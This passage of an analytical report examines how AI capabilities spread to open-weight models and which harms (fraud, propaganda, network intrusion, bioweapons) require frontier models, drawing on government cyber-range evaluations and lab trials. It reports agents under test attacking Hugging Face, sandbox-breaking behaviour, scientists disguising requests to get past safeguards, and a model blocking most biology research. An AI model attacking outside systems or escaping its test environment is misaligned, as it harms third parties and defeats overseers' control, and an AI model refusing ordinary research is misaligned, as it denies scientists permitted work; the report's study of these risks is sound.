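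Compression helps a follower that has the weights but not enough memory to run them. Quantisation, the most common method, stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the parameters introduces small errors, which usually harm performance more as compression increases. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantised models on ordinary consumer machines, and that the Qwen3.5 family of open models came out in February 2026 with quantised versions and instructions for running them locally.

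Small models have also improved. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to score 35 percent on a set of six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the benchmark scores of the best models within about a year.

### What a four-month lag leaves out

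Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gaps between closed laboratories may be no larger. Ho and colleagues, who use the same method of combining benchmarks as the index, found in late 2025 that the ten most capable models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. The frontier advances by 0.55 points a year, so that gap represents a little over four months of progress.

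Better training methods alone could not bring a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute so close, because the methods would have to improve a millionfold a year. The leading open developers must therefore have more than a hundredth of the leader's compute, better methods than the leader, or help from distillation, unless their models are less capable than their scores suggest. A combination of these seems likely.

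The scores probably exaggerate how quickly other developers catch up. Puri warns that developers may have fitted models to popular benchmarks without making them as useful as their scores suggest, and an average over many tests can hide a larger gap in one skill, such as hacking. Measuring from public release also leaves out the time a laboratory spends using a model privately. OpenAI's Astra, for example, solved ten open mathematics problems while it was still unreleased.

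Long tasks expose another weakness in the scores. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a task with n steps, all of which have to succeed. If a model fails each step with a small probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about

n = 0.69 / ε

steps. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right can manage about 69 of them, while one that gets 99.5 percent right can manage about 139. On a test of single steps, the two differ by half a percentage point, yet the better one can do jobs twice as long.

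Ho and colleagues provide a rough way to convert the open-weight lag into task length by comparing their capability scores with measurements by METR, a research organisation that records how long people need for the tasks that models can complete. On the fitted curve, four months of frontier progress roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle. The conversion rests on a small number of models, but it shows how a short lag can matter a great deal to someone who wants an agent to work unattended for a day and hardly at all to someone who wants a paragraph translated.

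### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

Falling prices spread a capability to people who will never train or download a model. Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Gomes cites an Epoch AI study in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 280-fold fall over nearly two years for performance equal to GPT-3.5, or about 19-fold a year. Puri finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was about 15 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been two years earlier, in early 2023, a fall of about fourfold a year.

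These figures are for tokens, but users pay for finished work, and reasoning models and agents use many more tokens per task. Suppose the token price falls 40-fold while tokens per task rise fivefold, the ratio Tom's Hardware reported between agents and people. The task then becomes only eight times cheaper. The true saving would probably be somewhat larger, because much of the increase in tokens comes from rereading, which is cheap.

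Much of the disagreement comes from what each side holds constant. The price of last year's capability falls very quickly. Customers who always move to the newest model see a slower fall, such as the 40 percent per task that Anthropic claimed for Opus 5.5, and they may spend more in total because they give the model harder work. The first price is the relevant one for the spread of an existing capability, but it concerns only use. As Gomes points out, a country that can buy cheap access to a model has not gained the ability to train one, and its supplier can still cut it off.

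### Whether small budgets catch up in the end

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage will eventually fade, however much it spends. They use a scaling law in which a model's error L depends on its compute C:

L = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

A small developer spends $1,000 on every model, which at first buys about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A frontier developer starts with the same amount but raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and methods multiply what each dollar achieves by 3.9 a year for both developers. On these assumptions, the gap in error peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the frontier developer is spending roughly 340,000 times as much, but both are so close to the minimum error of 1.7 that the extra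 money makes little difference.

The assumption that both benefit equally is doubtful, partly because of later work by the same three researchers and four colleagues. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated that two changes accounted for 88 percent of the decade's efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data. Both changes help large models most. For a model trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year, more slowly than chips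 did.

If the small developer's efficiency grows by a factor of 1.35 a year instead of 2.8, the gap in error rises to about 0.41 and is still 0.30 after ten years. This is too pessimistic, because $1,000 buys far more than 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. It also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters and did not test better data, distillation or methods developed after 2023. Even so, the experiments make it likely that a small developer training alone catches up more slowly than the usual efficiency figures imply. It still converges on the leader eventually, as long as its own efficiency keeps improving.

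Whether convergence in error matters depends on how one values the result. Fogelson and colleagues, including the three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, prove that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. It can persist on measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete. In chess, a cheap phone now beats every human player, so the gap has closed for anyone who only wants to defeat a grandmaster, but a larger computer may still beat the phone.

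The historical evidence is mixed on whether low-budget models are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models available at a fixed, low price had come much closer to the best models on one benchmark. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training budget, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also doubt that their argument holds for models that learn by trial and error, because such models can go beyond imitating human text, while the scaling law describes only how well a model predicts that text.

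A capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw, will probably reach small developers eventually, even if efficiency gains favour large ones. But an attacker who has to outpace a defender who has a newer model may never catch up through efficiency gains.

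## Which digital harms need a frontier model?

Once a capability has spread to small developers, criminals can use it too, so the risk of a given harm depends largely on the weakest model that is good enough to cause it. A program from 2019 was enough to make fake nude photographs, while taking over a well-secured company network without human help has so far required a model from the second half of 2026. Most other digital harms fall between these two. A criminal with a good enough model may still lack other things, such as email accounts, an audience or a way to move stolen money.

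### Fraud, fake images and automated propaganda

Puri, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated how much computing power four kinds of abuse would take using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based the scale of each on real events. He modeled the phishing campaign on a 2015 fraud against the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, in which criminals posing as colleagues got employees to transfer more than $46 million. The simulated campaign sent 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days. He modeled the propaganda campaign on a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted roughly 65,000 messages about the Brexit referendum. The third simulation generated about 100,000 fake nude images, and the fourth used a cloned voice to answer victims within a second or two.

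The propaganda campaign is the easiest to check. Running a language model takes about two operations for each parameter and token, a third of what training takes. Puri assumed 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, and a model with 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. Leaving out the instructions that the model reads before each post, the upper end is

2 × (30 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 100,000 × 100 = 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>

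operations. A chip doing 10<sup>13</sup> useful operations a second would finish in less than 17 hours. At the lower end, it would need about 17 minutes to write posts meant to last for weeks.

Puri measured the workloads on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. He then raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for work he had left out, such as looking up personal details about each victim. Ten V100s could still have run any of the campaigns, and he found that such a cluster would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

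Puri's central argument is that compute limits cannot stop these campaigns without also stopping ordinary work. Training thresholds don't cover them, since training a model with 30 billion parameters on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3 would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European Union's threshold. A government could instead limit the compute used to run models, but he calculated that five common workloads, including predicting protein structures and training a recommendation system, each need more compute than any of the four campaigns.

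That claim is slightly overstated. By Puri's own figures, transcribing a day's calls at a small call centre takes at most 10<sup>14</sup> operations, and screening a company's email for phishing takes at most 10<sup>15</sup>. Both are below the low estimate for the propaganda campaign, about 10<sup>16</sup>. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, and training the recommendation system takes even more. The argument still holds, because a limit strict enough to stop the propaganda would also stop a good deal of science and business. Puri accepts that compute limits could still restrain abuses whose harm grows with scale, such as mass surveillance.

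### Would such small models succeed?

The simulation shows that the campaigns would be cheap to run, but it doesn't show that they would fool anyone. Puri's evidence that small models are improving comes from a leaderboard of older tests on which the best model scored 52 percent. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, but he thinks they will soon be able to if they can't already.

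The evidence that small models are enough is strongest for fake images and speech. In experiments that Puri cites, people correctly identified fake faces about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They did about as well with synthetic speech, some of it from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. For phishing, the evidence is less direct. One study found that phishing emails by Anthropic's Claude 3.5, a leading model in 2024, were as persuasive as those by human experts. Puri adds that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. But people who prefer a model's answers to everyday questions may not find its phishing emails convincing.

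The historical cases also raise doubts about uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the tools already available. Fraudsters stole $46 million from Ubiquiti years before chatbots could write emails. Puri's simulation assumes that the attacker already controls employees' email accounts, and gaining that control was probably the harder part. The Brexit network needed 13,000 accounts, and a language model would have supplied only the text. AI probably helps such criminals most by letting them produce more text, write in languages they don't speak and hold conversations they don't have time for.

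Loss statistics are weak evidence of how large that help is. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion of losses from business email fraud in 2023 and named generative AI as a driver, but its total includes fraud committed without AI. In a survey by the security company McAfee, a quarter of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had, so the share who were victims themselves is much smaller. Investigators rarely learn which model a criminal used.

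Fake sexual images are the exception, because the software itself makes the abuse possible. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes using a variant of a lightweight image model called pix2pix. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Copies appeared on other sites after the original code repository closed, and Puri says that clones still contribute to extortion. The abuser needs a photograph of the victim and an ordinary computer, so this harm never depended on a frontier model. Platforms can remove the images and banks can stop payments to extortionists, but suppliers of advanced chips or models can't prevent people from making the images.

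### Persuasion in conversation

Propaganda may become more effective when a model can argue back. As Puri reports, Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as persuasive as many larger ones when each wrote a single political message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tested live conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

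In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, and competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved them by 8.3. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points in a third experiment. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their effect rose only to 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

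Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

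Hackenburg and colleagues tested only closed models from leading developers, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their results don't show that live persuasion requires a frontier model. Their explanation gives some reason to think a small model could also persuade people. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, it would write a 294-word reply in about four seconds, and its factual mistakes might not make it much less persuasive. But Opus 4.6 consistently did best, which suggests that quality matters too. Researchers would have to run the same live test on a small open model to find out.

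The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A separate experiment measured donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. AI raised them by 21 pence over the comparison group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by nearly 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

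A campaign would also have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. For mass persuasion, the number of people reached may matter more than the effect on each. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if frontier models turn out to be much better persuaders, power could pass to their developers, who decide which positions the models will argue for.

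### A simulated attack on a company network

Breaking into computer systems depends much more on which model an attacker has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the simulated attack, which has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

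In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In July, British and American government testers also tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
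| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | — | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | closed | — | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

As with other long tasks, small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often a model finishes an attack. If every step were equally difficult, a model that finished one attack in ten would succeed at about 93 percent of steps, one that finished three in ten at about 96 percent, and one that finished six in ten at about 98 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and models often get stuck on a particular one.

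Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would have about a 15 percent chance of finishing at most one attack. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, since the most capable American models in the joint assessment averaged 28.5.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than most real targets because it has no security staff and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but did not conclude that it could defeat a well-defended one.

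### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers restrict access to their most capable closed hacking models but cannot do the same for open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore estimated how long comparable skills take to become available without restrictions. AISI tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst to those requiring ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier.

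On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

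AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models sometimes generalise less well than their scores imply. Anthropic competes with the developers of these models, but Clark's explanation is consistent with AISI's results.

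In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months for open models means that the best closed models can complete tasks about two to three times as long as open models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, and AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

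Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first model that anyone could download to complete a simulated network attack, came very soon after the first model of any kind to do so. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July 2026, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it has since done so. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, found the model significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. On a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored about 32 percent and the leading American models 76, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

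Kimi K3 is also much larger than the models in Puri's simulation. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so storing them would require at least six of the GB300 chips in the earlier rack example. A criminal could still rent that much hardware.

Cost is a minor obstacle. AISI allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, which it priced at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards also did little to hinder the tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally.

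### A harder network

By the end of 2026, frontier models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with much stronger security and no planted weaknesses, in which models had to take administrative control of the network's research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

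Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of tokens, and its fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long and cost $429. At these prices, an attacker's main problem would be getting such a model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

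Real attackers would face further difficulties. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the simulation's gaps. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for and responding to intruders. AISI had turned off one important Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation.

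AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so other developers' models may be equally capable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models trailed by four to seven months here as well, one would match it between January and April 2027, though Kimi K3's results suggest that it could take longer. Defenders can use the closed models during this delay to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, but the delay doesn't help organisations that leave their systems unpatched.

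These results partly support both views of control. The most dangerous hacking skills appeared first in a few developers' largest models, as the chokepoint view predicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows how much difference one generation can make. But in less than four months, an open model could complete an attack that only frontier models had managed before, as the diffusion view predicts. Attacks at a new level of difficulty seem to require a frontier model, but only for a short time.

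### Harm inside the laboratory

A frontier model can also do damage before anyone outside its developer has access to it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not involve a customer's request or stolen weights. Other developers have since disclosed similar incidents with their own agents.

Testing is risky because evaluators want to know the most a model can do. They may switch off its safeguards, set it a difficult objective and let it work unattended for hours, as AISI did with Zero Energy. Safety then depends on how well the test environment contains the model, and even specialists make mistakes when building one. AISI's own configuration error gave the Astra models more access than intended, but nobody outside was at risk because AISI had disconnected the simulation from the internet.

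Developers also have models that outsiders have never seen. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI tested first. An accident inside a lab can therefore involve a more capable model than any on sale.

This kind of risk is concentrated at the model layer, in the few companies that train the most capable systems. Export controls do little to reduce it, because American rules allow these companies to buy advanced chips. Screening users doesn't help when the developer is the user. Outsiders can't tell from disclosed incidents how often such accidents happen, because they don't know how many have gone unreported. The test results suggest why these accidents became serious in 2026. Until that spring, AISI had not seen a model complete even its simulated attack on a weakly defended network. As open models catch up, a careless company that runs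 its own agents could have the same kind of accident.

### The least capable model that suffices

The table orders the harms roughly by how capable a model they require. The last column gives the time between the first demonstration with a frontier model and the first evidence that a freely available one could do the same.

| Harm | Model needed | Other bottleneck | Evidence | How long the frontier requirement lasted |
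|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Small image model | A photograph of the victim | Strong: widespread use since 2019 | Never existed |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Small speech and language models | A recording of the voice; a way to collect the money | Moderate: listening tests, and the simulation by Puri | None shown |
| Phishing | Probably under 32 billion parameters | Email accounts; moving the money | Moderate: the small-model evidence is indirect | Less than two years, if general rankings are a fair guide |
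| Automated propaganda in short posts | About 7 billion parameters | Accounts and an audience | Moderate for persuasion, weak for effects on votes | None shown |
| Persuasion in live conversation | Unknown | People willing to talk at length | Strong for closed models in Hackenburg and colleagues; small models untested | Unknown |
| Taking over a weakly defended network | Very large open-weight model | Initial access; several data-centre chips | Good in simulation, from AISI and NIST | Under four months for a first success; longer for reliable success |
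| Taking over a well-secured network | Frontier model from late 2026 | Initial access; a model without safeguards; human defenders | One simulation, from AISI | Not known to have ended by December 2026 |
| Accidental attacks by agents under test | Frontier model, possibly unreleased | A flaw in the test environment | Real incidents, of unknown frequency | Probably as long as for deliberate attacks |

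## Which biological, chemical and military harms need a frontier model?

Fraud and hacking happen on computers, so a capable model can do much of the work itself. For a biological or chemical weapon, someone has to make a physical substance, which takes a design, practised hands, materials and equipment. Suppose a group has some chance of getting past each of these barriers once it has passed the ones before. Its overall chance of success is then

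P = p(design) × p(skill) × p(materials) × p(equipment)

Perfecting one factor can multiply P by at most one divided by that factor's present value, so the lowest factor leaves the most room for improvement. Suppose a group has an 80 percent chance of finding a workable design but only a 5 percent chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. A model that made its designs perfect would raise its overall chance of success by a quarter, while one that raised its chance in the laboratory to 10 percent would double the overall chance.

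Two kinds of AI system can affect these factors. General language models such as Claude and GPT advise people, write plans and run software. Specialised biological models work directly on the sequences and structures of proteins, genomes and small molecules. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, shows how different the two kinds are. The table separates the survey's frontier language models from the rest.

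| | Frontier language models | Specialised biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | up to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the largest known run | 10<sup>17</sup> to about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Main builders | a few large companies | universities |
| Typical users | anyone with an account | trained scientists |
| Share with documented safeguards | 95% | 1.4% |

### Can a chatbot teach laboratory work?

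*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked independently on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

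Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, respectively. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

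They later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 percent could complete it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. AI therefore probably helps beginners modestly, but it could also help them a lot or slightly hinder them.

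The AI group did get further before failing. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Models often made mistakes when working with genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to notice them. The main barrier for these participants was probably a lack of tacit skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by watching and doing. The trial did not test the other physical barriers because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

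### What mid-2025 models can tell us

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic now considers Opus 4 too weak to have meaningfully helped a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic's newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. They can also work as agents, searching the literature and running analyses for hours. Beginners in the trial had to do this mostly themselves.

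Written tests cannot show how much this improvement would help a beginner. On one virology test, experts scored 0.22 on average and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. But models from mid-2025 already outperformed experts on tests of this kind, and they gave beginners little measurable help. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, and that trials in physical laboratories are probably necessary to find out.

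The trial is better evidence about models that anyone can now download. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in biology, as they do on general tests, they caught up with the trial's models around the turn of 2026. Developers can't turn on safety filters for downloaded copies, so the trial's unfiltered models are a fair stand-in. The result is somewhat reassuring about beginners who use open models of that generation, but it provides little evidence about experts or the best models of late 2026.

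### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential, and to use it. It meets CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

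Throughout 2026, Anthropic treated its best models as meeting CB-1 but judged that they fell short of CB-2. In June, it called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same two conclusions for Mythos 5.1 and, in its *System Card* (2026), for Opus 5.5. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the November model, Mythos 5.2, did not trigger CB-2 either.

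These judgments are compatible with the laboratory trial. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so the company assumes that it does and applies the matching protections. Anthropic has not shown that a person with a science degree could succeed with the model's help.

The evidence on CB-2 concerns people who already have expertise. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight equal to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of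 plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

Mythos 5.2 saved participants more time than Opus 5.5. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's testers have repeatedly found that its models overrate their own ideas and make errors that only knowledgeable users catch. The models therefore seem to reduce the need for design knowledge mainly for people who already have a lot of it.

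Outsiders have reasons to treat the CB-2 decision cautiously. thezvi agrees with it but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points to the company's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. Panels this small can also disagree widely, as the chemists did. Anthropic has also reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

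### Safeguards, and the people they are for

The developer of a closed model can give different people different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable is available to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. When Fable blocks a biology request, the older Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable blocks most biology research tasks, so ordinary scientists bear much of the burden of this caution.

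The filters work only where the developer has turned them on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Even when filters are running, customers and governments have no agreed way to tell whether they work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

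CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases from a report Anthropic published in September 2026, all involving working scientists rather than beginners. Anthropic banned them but could not say that they intended harm, because the same research may lead to a vaccine or a weapon. One appeared to be working for a military research body, according to The Indian Express, and those involved disguised the purpose of their work to get past the safeguards.

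Working scientists are likely to have laboratory skills, and many have access to equipment and materials, so good advice might remove one of their last barriers. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The scientists either found older models useful or hoped to, which weakens the idea that only the newest model is worth misusing, but the cases do not show that an older model's help was enough to produce a weapon.

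### Models that design proteins and genomes

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is one of the largest specialised models. It learned to predict DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA, so the usual formula gives

6 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

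EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train ESM3, its largest protein model. Training Evo 2 took less than a two-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. ESM3 and Evo 2 both fall below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, though at the rate DeepSeek reported it would cost less than $2 million. A well-funded research institute could afford either amount.

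Most specialised models are far smaller, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. Scientists often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey began this way, and 58 of those were built on one family of protein models, ESM-2. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress in this field more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. A limit on chips would therefore have little effect on these models unless it was strict enough to interfere with ordinary university research.

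The survey's percentages imply that only about 17 of nearly 1,200 specialised models have any safeguards. For roughly six of those, developers left dangerous sequences out of the training data, as they did with some viruses for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3. Epoch AI warns that someone with the weights and the missing data can train the ability back in. Other developers rely on safety training after the main training run. Only about one of the 17 models has checks on requests or outputs during use, which are the main protection on Claude and GPT.

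The missing safeguards matter only if a model can do something dangerous, and many of these models have no obvious misuse. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier survey, found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards than the rest. A risk index by RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a better guide to the danger. They identified 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easy it was to obtain.

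RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning they needed a closer look. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5 percent) are fully open source. Developers in 24 countries built the 57 tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, concludes that controls on hardware exports often miss such tools.

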